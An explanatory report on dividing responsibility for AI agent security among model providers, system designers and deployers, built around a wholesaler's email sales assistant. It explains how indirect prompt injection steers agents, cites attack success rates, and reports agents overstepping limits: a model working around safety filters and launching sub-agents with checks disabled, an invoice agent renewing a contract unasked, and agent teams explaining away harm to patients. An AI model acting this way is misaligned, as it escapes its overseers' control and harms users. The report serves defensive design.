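# Who is responsible for securing AI agents: model providers, system designers and deployers

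## What changes when a language model becomes an agent?

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model, a program that produces text, chooses and carries out actions over several steps towards a goal. While a person decides what to do with a chatbot's answer, an agent can itself search a company's files, change a database, run code or send a message, often with nobody watching each step. Securing an agent means keeping its actions within what its owner has authorised, even when the model makes a mistake or an outsider tries to misdirect it. Several companies usually contribute to a single agent, and they, the courts and the legislatures are still working out how to divide responsibility for securing it.

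### The agent cycle

A language model takes in text and returns text. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding agents, states that the model "never acts on its own". The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its instructions, passes it data and carries out its requests. Each request names a tool, which is a function or service the model can call, for example to send an email or edit a database.

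Suppose a wholesaler of restaurant equipment runs a sales assistant of this kind. The assistant reads the email that arrives at the sales address, looks up the sender's customer record, edits the record where something has changed, and sends a reply. One morning the owner of a café writes that she has moved and wants her next order to go to the new address. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes the cycle for programming work, and it is the same for email:

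1. The harness assembles the *context*, the full text from which the model will work. It contains standing instructions (the *system prompt*), a description of each tool, and the café owner's email.
2. The model returns a short piece of text in a fixed format, naming a tool and its inputs: search the customer database for this sender.
3. The harness checks the request against its permission rules and, if they allow it, runs the search.
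4. The harness adds the result to the context and sends the whole text back to the model.
5. The model proposes an edit to the delivery address, and on a later round an email confirming the change. The harness treats each request as it treated the search. When the model returns text with no tool request in it, the loop ends.

Between steps 2 and 3, the action is still only text. Whoever built the harness decides whether the program runs the request, refuses it, or holds it until a person approves. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, finds a design decision at every step of the cycle. The safeguards these decisions produce are part of the harness, not the model. Without a cap on the number of rounds, an agent can loop indefinitely. Without permission checks, the program runs destructive requests, and without a stored log, nobody can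 later reconstruct what happened.

The context also combines the wholesaler's instructions, the café owner's email and the database's reply into one stretch of text, so anyone who can write to the sales address can add to what the model reads. Prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in such text, depends on this.

Liu contrasts agents with older scripted workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps and the model fills in particular ones. The programmer can therefore list in advance everything the workflow will do. In an agent, the model picks its own steps, so the builder can set only the conditions under which it does so. Many commercial products combine the two by giving the model some freedom within a fixed procedure.

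Memory further separates agents from chatbots. A model alone retains nothing between runs, but many harnesses store notes and feed them back later. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that a planted document can corrupt these notes and affect an unrelated session weeks later. At the wholesaler, such a document might leave a false note about where to send a customer's invoices, which the assistant reads the following month.

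### From a wrong sentence to a wrong record

Suppose the wholesaler has two customers called Harbour Café, and the model confuses them. If a salesperson had pasted the email into a chatbot and asked for a draft reply, the draft would have contained an error, perhaps a wrong order number, which the salesperson had a fair chance of catching. An agent that makes the same mistake writes the new address into the other café's record, so that café's deliveries go to the wrong place. It may then attach that café's order history to its reply, which gives one customer's commercial data to another.

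An agent's tools determine which of its mistakes cause damage. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. The assistant searches the database with a perception tool and makes edits and sends emails with action tools. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from public servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that Anthropic created for connecting models to outside tools and data. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use. Stein estimates use from downloads, which do not show whether anyone called the tool, and the count excludes connectors that companies build privately. However, a rise this large is unlikely to come from the counting method alone. Software work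 accounts for 90% of the downloads, so an office assistant like the wholesaler's is not yet the typical agent.

Read access is less risky than write access, but it is not harmless. An assistant that could only search the customer database could not corrupt its records. If it could also send email, it could leak them.

Some actions are also hard to undo. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that writes to people outside the organisation. The wholesaler can restore the overwritten address if the harness kept the old one, but it cannot recall the email. The framework adds that agents work too fast for a supervisor to catch every unauthorised step in time, and that an early error can spread through later steps. The wrong address, for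 example, can go from the customer record to the delivery note and then to the invoice.

### The parties

At least six kinds of party have a stake in the assistant. In the example, a software firm built it on another company's model and sold it to the wholesaler.

| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the language model and supplies it to the software firm | Training, the model's resistance to manipulation, the timing of new versions |
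| System designer | The software firm that built the assistant | Instructions, choice of tools, permission checks, approval steps, logs |
| Tool provider | The makers of the email and database connectors | What each tool can do and how it checks the caller |
| Deployer | The wholesaler, which runs the assistant under its own authority | Which mailbox and records the assistant can reach, and who supervises it |
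| User | The wholesaler's sales staff | Daily instructions and approvals |
| Affected third party | Customers, including both cafés | Almost nothing |

The café owner supplies text to the assistant but is not really its user. She did not choose the assistant and may not know it exists. IMDA's simplified diagram of the supply chain runs from model developers to end users and leaves out people in her position.

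Other classifications divide these roles differently. IMDA adds platform providers, which stand between the model developer and the firm that builds the application. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the European Union's AI Act distinguishes between model providers, system providers and deployers. Chu uses the single term "operator" for whoever authorises tools, picks the MCP servers and sets the logging policy, so it covers both the software firm and the wholesaler. US bills usually call the model provider the developer.

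One company often holds several of these roles. PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, built an agent that drafts sections of internal reports, and its own staff use it, so the firm is both system designer and deployer. Anthropic trains the Claude models and also sells Claude Code and Claude Cowork, which are finished agents. For customers of those products, Anthropic is both model provider and system designer, so a rule that moved duties from one role to the other would still leave those duties with Anthropic.

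Design decisions can also pass to deployers and users. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings that let users choose, for each action, whether Claude may always proceed, must ask first, or is not allowed to act. A wholesaler that switches off an approval step because it slows the sales team down has made a design decision, even if its contract with the software firm describes it differently.

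### Model-level and agent-level risk

The software firm could sell two versions of the assistant. One searches records and drafts replies for a salesperson to send. The other edits records and sends the replies itself. Both use the same model, so any test of the model alone gives the same result for both, even though only the second version can overwrite an address.

Model-level risk is judged from the model alone, based on its capabilities, training and answers to test prompts. Agent-level risk depends on what the whole system can read, change and reach, and on who supervises it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, attributes many of the most serious dangers of agents to the way models are built into systems with tools, data and authority, rather than to single outputs.

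Bank risk departments keep an inventory of the statistical models in use, with each one's purpose, inputs, outputs and validation status. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) argue in *Recursive Governance* that this inventory is inadequate for agents. It has no place to record that one agent can only read while another, equally accurate, can write to a trading system. It also assumes that a model stays the same until the bank changes it, but an outside provider can replace the model an agent uses on its own schedule, and the bank's earlier validation then doesn't cover the system in use.

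Testing each part of an agent separately can miss problems that arise only when the parts work together. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of add-on skills that each pass a safety review but break the rules when combined. The assistant's search and email tools could do the same.

The model still matters to agent-level risk. Stein seems right that the model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, while the tools determine whether the misbehaviour does harm. A fault in a popular model also reaches every agent that runs on it, which is more agents than any single deployer's precautions can protect. This is a reason to keep some duties with the model provider.

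### Why governance began with the model

Most rules and voluntary commitments for advanced AI were designed around the model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reasoning. For years, progress came largely from training larger models on more data with more computing power, so it seemed that developers could measure a model's abilities before release. Only a few companies could afford to train models at that scale, so regulators had few companies to regulate.

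That view shaped how models are tested and regulated. Developers run capability tests to see whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Their safety frameworks tie safeguards and release decisions to the results. Some laws attach extra duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the first US state laws on frontier developers apply to the same few companies.

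The picture fitted agents less well as more of their ability came from outside the model. Liu cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5, a now-obsolete OpenAI model, solved 48.1% of the programming problems in a standard test by itself and 95.1% inside an agent loop. Testing the model alone would have missed about half of what the system could do. Developers do test their models with common harnesses, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that they can anticipate everything outsiders will build. They also report the counterargument that the most impressive agent systems ran on models at or near the frontier, so the model may still be the best place to intervene. They conclude that governance of systems, organisations and agents should supplement model-level rules, not replace them. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, a model provider with an interest in where the duties fall.

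Capability tests also miss some harmful agents because they look for models powerful enough to be dangerous if misused. The wholesaler's assistant doesn't need that much power to do harm. A mediocre model with write access to the customer database is enough, and no compute threshold or weapons test would flag the product.

### The claim about responsibility

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforcing security rules in the software outside the model. On this view, better model training is still useful, but an agent's security must not depend on it alone.

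A broader claim based on that engineering position is that responsibility for securing agents should move from the model provider towards whoever designs the system. In the example, the software firm chose the tools and wrote the permission checks, and it could have required a person to approve any change of address. The model provider may never have heard of the wholesaler. Timing also supports the claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that basic architectural choices become difficult to change during design, and that the opportunity to add meaningful controls can shrink sharply once an agent is in use.

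However, knowing where a check works best does not settle who should be responsible if it is missing, or whether a small software firm has the staff and information to take on that duty. Some protections also work better upstream. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a model that can reproduce sensitive material from its training data. The model's provider can limit this at the source more reliably than hundreds of agent builders could by each adding their own filter.

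## Why can a safer model not secure an agent by itself?

Suppose the model provider trains the model behind the sales assistant to resist manipulation as well as anyone now can. The assistant still has to read whatever arrives at the sales address. Someone emails an ordinary question about an oven and, further down in the same email, tells the assistant to send them another customer's order history.

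### Instructions inside data

The software firm meant the assistant to treat emails as data to work on, not commands to follow. But the model receives emails and commands in the same stretch of text. Harnesses mark where each part begins, and providers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a retrieved document, but this is a learned tendency that nothing in the model's construction enforces. The model also cannot ignore every request in an email, because the assistant exists to act on some of them, such as the café owner's request for delivery to her new address.

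Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and a carelessly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and input. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and advised them to concentrate on reducing the risk and impact of attacks.

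Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison popularised the name "prompt injection" that September. In these early cases the attacker was the user, who typed text that overrode the instructions of the product's builder. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker doesn't need to use the product, only to leave an instruction in a web page, document or email that somebody else's assistant will read. The paper demonstrated successful attacks on several models, including GPT-4. The indirect form is the main worry for the wholesaler, because outsiders have more reason than its sales staff to attack the assistant.

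*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking. Jailbreaking usually means getting a model to break its safety rules, for example by explaining how to make a weapon. Sending out an order history breaks no such rule, and the sales manager could properly ask for it, so a provider cannot train the model to refuse every such request.

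### The confused deputy

Security engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case from a commercial computer that many customers shared. Its compiler, a program that turns code into runnable software, kept usage statistics in a system directory that also held the billing records, so it had permission to write there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no right to change the file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

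Hardy's "deputy" is a program that acts for someone else but uses its own authority. A cleverer compiler would probably have made the same mistake, because it received the file name without any record of what the user was allowed to change.

The sales assistant is in the same position. It can read every customer's record because it serves every customer, while the café owner cannot access any of them directly. When her email leads the assistant to search the database, the database checks the assistant's credentials, not hers. Prompt injection makes the old problem much wider because the writer of an email can try to steer the assistant towards anything its tools permit, whereas Hardy's user could choose only a file name.

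Some failures of this type need no hidden instruction. Suppose an impostor sends an email in the café owner's name with a false delivery address. The request looks like those the assistant handles every day and contains no manipulation for the model to resist. Only a check outside the email, such as a call to the phone number on file, would expose the fraud.

Staff can cause a similar failure by accident. A trainee who is not allowed to see customers' credit terms can get them by asking an assistant that has access to them. Natanzi and Tang write that assistants that search company documents can leak private data even when the underlying model is safe. The model cannot learn from training what the trainee is allowed to see, but the software firm can build the system so that each request carries the permissions of the person making it.

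### How often attacks succeed

Providers measure resistance by placing a model in a simulated working environment, planting instructions in the emails, web pages or files it reads, and counting how often the model follows them. They publish many of the results in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from an August 2026 update. The version called Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the product's instructions. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in other models. But Sol failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, in which the attack's instructions arrive through a tool. The Terra and Luna versions failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of these.

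Anthropic breaks its results down further by setting and number of attempts. The security firm Gray Swan supplies some of the tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers a model from 2025, and later reports by VentureBeat and The Decoder cover its successors.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
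| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
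| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, against an adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

Training has made models much more resistant to attack. Opus 5 failed the Gray Swan test 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In tests of browser agents, which read and click through web pages, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, shows an even steeper fall between Opus 4.6 and a later model, Mythos Preview. Without safeguards, the failure rate fell from 80.41% to 0.68% for browser agents and from 17.8% to 0.43% for agents that operate a whole computer. The only comparison for Google is older. In the Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, rival models such as Gemini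 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had failure rates as high as 92%.

The setting matters as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but failed against more than one in six when using a graphical interface. Results can also vary widely for one model in one kind of task. In Anthropic's own browser test of Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and 1.4% of the attacks succeeded with Anthropic's improved safeguards. Gray Swan's figure for the same model is 63%, but it counts whether any of 100 attempts succeeded, while Anthropic's is the share of all attacks that succeeded. A buyer who saw only one of these figures would badly misjudge the risk.

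Safeguards, the protections a provider puts around a model, also complicate the comparison. In the browser test, they cut the rate for Opus 4.6 from 80.41% to 7.43%. The software firm would need to know whether it gets these safeguards or only the model when it builds its own harness.

A new model version can also be safer overall but weaker against some attacks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the document, but it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) locates the weakness in text that staff paste in themselves. Pasted text arrives as part of the user's own message, so the model has even less basis for treating it as untrusted. If the wholesaler's staff often paste customers' emails into the assistant,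 an upgrade that is safer on average could make their own use less safe.

A high score on an injection benchmark also doesn't show that a model resists other kinds of deception. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside injection benchmark, but reports that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. An attacker could exploit this tendency with an email claiming that the sales manager has already approved a refund.

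These percentages do not measure the probability of a breach at a particular company, as TechRepublic points out about OpenAI's results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not prove that a model is reliable across settings. Published defences have generally done worse against attackers who study them and adapt.

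### Repeated attempts

A low success rate is less reassuring when the attacker can try again, and an email costs almost nothing to send. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all of *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the rate to 0.1% still leaves the agent open to a patient attacker, who reaches the same 63% after about 1,000 attempts.

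Real attempts are not independent. Gray Swan measured a 4.7% success rate for a single attempt on Opus 4.5. From that rate, the formula predicts about 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The difference is larger for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, where the single-attempt rate was 17.8%. Independent attempts would have passed 78% by the eighth, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200.

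The most likely reason is that some test scenarios are much harder to attack than others. An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that each try has a 1% chance of success in every scenario, so that 100 tries have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. It could also mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. In that case, 100 tries against a randomly chosen scenario have only a 1% chance of succeeding at all. A company whose set-up matches the vulnerable scenario gets no protection from the model's resistance in the other 99.

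Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, so the risk can rise faster than the formula predicts. An attack that works on one wholesaler's assistant will probably work on others that run the same product, so successes may come in clusters. But failed attempts can also expose the attacker. If the software firm logs suspicious requests and the wholesaler blocks the sender after the fifth, the attacker never gets 100 tries.

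Any success rate therefore needs to be reported with the number of attempts. The 2.0% for Opus 5 is the rate at which an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, whereas the 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol is the rate for single attempts. The gap between the results is larger than it looks, although the tests also differ.

### Risk in the arrangement of agents

An agent can also fail without an attacker. Suppose the software firm splits the assistant into three agents, one to read emails, one to edit records and one to write replies. Each may do its job correctly while none checks that the reply is going to the customer whose record has just changed.

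*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and all five models tested are Claude models. In one experiment, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records to learn from, and the researchers scored the finished program on 100 others, 28 of which were sepsis cases.

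The task required agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less, but no one could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which raised the average to $1,445 even with no false alarms. The agents therefore had to either overspend or miss patients who would die.

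The researchers gave the task to a lone agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders, and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder, and the coders could not message each other. On Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the lone agent. The gap was 36 points on Opus 4.7 and 35 on Opus 4.6, but only about 5 on Opus 4.1 and 1 on Sonnet 4.6.

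The other software task did not fit the pattern in these figures, where more capable models made worse teams. In that task, agents built a program to recommend news articles, and a target for views conflicted with a limit on misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on a different task. In other tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams on Opus 4.1 scored clearly worse for ethics than a lone consultant agent, and most of the other models showed smaller gaps.

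The transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest a cause. Agents in teams ran the complete program on patient records less often than lone agents did, so they less often discovered that it missed patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to fix it, and some treated the problem as another agent's job or explained it away. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Across the five models, the lone agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4 after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only on Opus 4.7.

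Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped with only some models. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and also named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by about 32 points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 for the safety lead alone and 15 for the specification alone. In the news task, it brought most models to within a few points of the lone agent, but left an 8-point gap on Opus 4.6.

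Whoever assembles the team makes these choices. A model provider could try to train its models to look beyond their assigned part, but Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within a task is often sensible, and that an agent that freely exceeds its assignment can also be unsafe. Training a model to take more initiative could also make it more likely to bypass safeguards. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it starting further agents with those checks disabled. In these cases, which made up less than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, the model was trying to finish the user's task.

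The researchers deliberately chose tasks with conflicting goals, so the sepsis figures are not a forecast for a team of sales agents. But such conflicts are fairly ordinary. A wholesaler that wants both quick replies and careful checks of every address change is asking its agents to make a similar trade-off.

### When a low rate is good enough

Better models may still make prompt injection rare enough to tolerate. Companies keep using email even though they know some employees will fall for fraudulent messages. The recent results support this view, even though OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve the problem. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browsing.

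Whether a given success rate is tolerable depends on how many attempts the agent will face and how much harm one success would do. Suppose the wholesaler receives 50,000 emails a year and one in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, which makes 50 attempts a year. At a success rate of 2%, the wholesaler should expect about one successful attack a year, and at 0.1% about one every 20 years.

If the assistant can only draft replies for a salesperson to send, a successful attack will usually produce an odd draft, and either rate is acceptable. Either rate is also acceptable for an agent that sorts enquiries or summarises public web pages, because mistakes are easy to correct and there is little worth stealing. Both rates are much harder to accept for an agent that can issue refunds or email confidential records, because a single successful attack could cost more than the agent saves in a year.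 A determined attacker would also make more than the wholesaler's usual 50 attempts.

For the model provider, attacks add up across customers. If 10,000 companies run similar assistants on its model and each suffers one successful attack every 20 years, there are about 500 successful attacks a year. The provider therefore has a strong reason to keep improving the model, even if each company may have little reason to worry.

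For high-stakes agents, it is also difficult to show that the rate is low enough. A run of 129 scenarios with no successful attack is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, a tester would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success, and those attempts would have to resemble those of real attackers.

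## What can a system designer do that a model provider cannot?

The software firm that builds the sales assistant can limit what a successful attack achieves, even if it cannot say how often attacks will succeed. It decides which records the assistant can open, where its emails can go and which actions need a person's approval. The model provider cannot make these decisions because it supplies the same model to thousands of products and does not know which of the wholesaler's customers may see which order.

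### Access, credentials and isolation

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. The original assistant breaks this rule because its one login opens every customer's record. To answer the café owner, it needs only her contact details and open orders. The harness can match the sender to a customer record before giving the assistant access to that record alone. If an email then tricks the model into requesting another customer's order history, the database rejects the request. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to agents used by staff, which should have at most the access rights of the person using them.

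Even an agent with narrow access can use it for something outside its task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. OpenAI recommends tying permissions to the task, so that the agent can process routine invoices but needs separate approval for a new commitment.

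The guide also advises against long-lived passwords and keys. Instead, a separate service can issue a credential when a task begins that works for one resource and soon expires. For example, the assistant might get access to the café's record for five minutes. A thief who obtained the credential the next day could not use it. The service can also keep the credential out of the text the model reads, so that a malicious email cannot trick the model into revealing it.

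Isolated execution, or sandboxing, limits the damage from code that an agent runs. If the assistant runs a short program to read a price list attached to an email, that program should have no access to the network or to other files. A harness does not provide this isolation automatically. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Sandboxing also does not block the channels that the assistant is supposed to use. Even if the program cannot upload the customer database, an assistant with broad database access could still email an extract from it.

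### Dangerous combinations of access

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test for such combinations. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes input from untrustworthy sources.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

The original sales assistant has all three capabilities, since it reads strangers' emails, opens customer records, and makes edits and sends messages. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, which usually means a person's approval.

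The firm could remove any one of these three capabilities. An assistant that read only trusted senders' emails would be little use to a sales team that wants new customers. An assistant without access to customer records could answer general questions about ovens but not about anyone's order. The remaining option is to restrict the assistant's actions, so that it drafts replies for a salesperson to send or writes only to approved recipients. Meta suggests the same restriction for an assistant that manages a personal inbox.

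The rule breaks the path from an attacker's text through private data to the outside world, even if the model fails to recognise the attack. This works only if the designer classifies every tool correctly. A web search tool, for example, can send data out as well as read it, because an agent that composes its own web addresses can put private data into them. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant may therefore visit only addresses that trusted sources return. The rule also limits how autonomous agents can be, which matters because the agents companies most want often need all three properties.

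Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, aimed at the worst results of prompt injection. The rule does not cover an agent's ordinary mistakes, so a drafting assistant that follows it can still confuse the two customers called Harbour Café.

### Six design patterns

A system designer can preserve more of an agent's usefulness by separating the part that reads untrusted text from the part that decides on actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current kinds of language model, so the six design patterns they propose all restrict what the agent can do.

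| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which item the model picks | The agent handles only requests the designer foresaw |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | The content of those calls, such as the text of an email | The agent cannot change course |
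| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document | The task must divide into independent pieces |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | The values that the reading model extracts | The designer must build and maintain the separation |
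| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | The data that passes through the program | The model must foresee every step |
| Context-minimisation | The harness deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | The first step, such as a database query | The answer cannot reflect what the user wrote |

In the dual LLM pattern, the planning model handles untrusted values without seeing them. Suppose a salesperson tells the assistant to record the new address from the café owner's email. The reading model finds the address, and ordinary software stores it under a label such as ADDRESS-1. The planning model then issues a command to put ADDRESS-1 in the delivery field, and the software substitutes the real text when it carries out the command. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the address, but it never reaches the planning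 model, which is the one that can use tools.

These guarantees hold only if the tools are as limited as they look. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that has committed to using only two harmless-looking commands, one to find files and one to move them. An attacker could still get the assistant to find a confidential file and move it to a public drive.

Most of the patterns also assume that a trusted request arrives before any untrusted data. The example email assistant has such a request, because its owner gives it a command and it can plan before opening any messages. The sales assistant has no such command when an outside email arrives, since the email is itself the request. An instruction like "Deal with the sales inbox" names no action and leaves the agent to do whatever the emails call for. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeed far more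 often with this kind of instruction.

The software firm can solve this by writing the plans itself, one for each common type of request. The model then only chooses a plan and fills in a few fields. This is the action-selector pattern, and it is safe only if every plan on the list is safe to run for whoever sent the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues arrive at a similar design for a furniture retailer's customer service chatbot, which could act only on the current customer's data.

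### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed the code-then-execute pattern furthest in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Google DeepMind's system, CaMeL, which they describe there, addresses a weakness in the dual LLM pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that an attacker who cannot change the plan can still change the data in it. If the plan is to send a document to the address in some meeting notes, a hidden instruction in the notes can make the reading model return the attacker's address.

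Suppose a salesperson tells a CaMeL version of the assistant to send Harbour Café the invoice mentioned in its last email. The planning model sees only this request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
email   = get_last_email(sender="Harbour Café")
number  = ask_reading_model("Find the invoice number", email)
invoice = get_invoice(number)
send_email(to=address_on_file("Harbour Café"), attachment=invoice)
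```

A purpose-built interpreter runs the program line by line. It attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. The tags follow the data. In the usual scheme for tracking information flow, a value *z* computed from *x* and *y* has all the sources of both, and only people who may read both inputs may read the result:

sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

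readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. A policy for `send_email` might require that the recipient be trusted and permitted to read the attachment. If someone has planted another customer's invoice number in the email, the program fetches that customer's invoice, but the interpreter blocks the `send_email` call because Harbour Café is not permitted to read it. When a policy does not allow an action, the system can refuse it or ask the user.

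CaMeL therefore guarantees that injected text cannot add a step to the program or send data where the policies forbid, even if the attacker completely controls the reading model's answers. The guarantee depends on an honest user request, a working interpreter, correct tags and policies that cover every dangerous flow. CaMeL does not check whether the data is true, so a planted number for a different Harbour Café invoice would pass every check, and the café would get the wrong document.

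Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge is a burden. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL's strictest setting stopped every attack that used false data, while looser settings let some through. It also reports that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems.

On AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL reduced successful attacks to almost none and still completed many of the tasks. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts, and a real attacker can adapt. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against adaptive attacks and found that most either made the agent considerably less useful or remained insecure, although some that restrict the agent's actions still gave protection. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026)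 describes a system that restricts actions and tracks data flows, as CaMeL does, but uses a single agent instead of separate planning and reading models. It completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL and blocked all but one of the injections. In the one that succeeded, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that named another.

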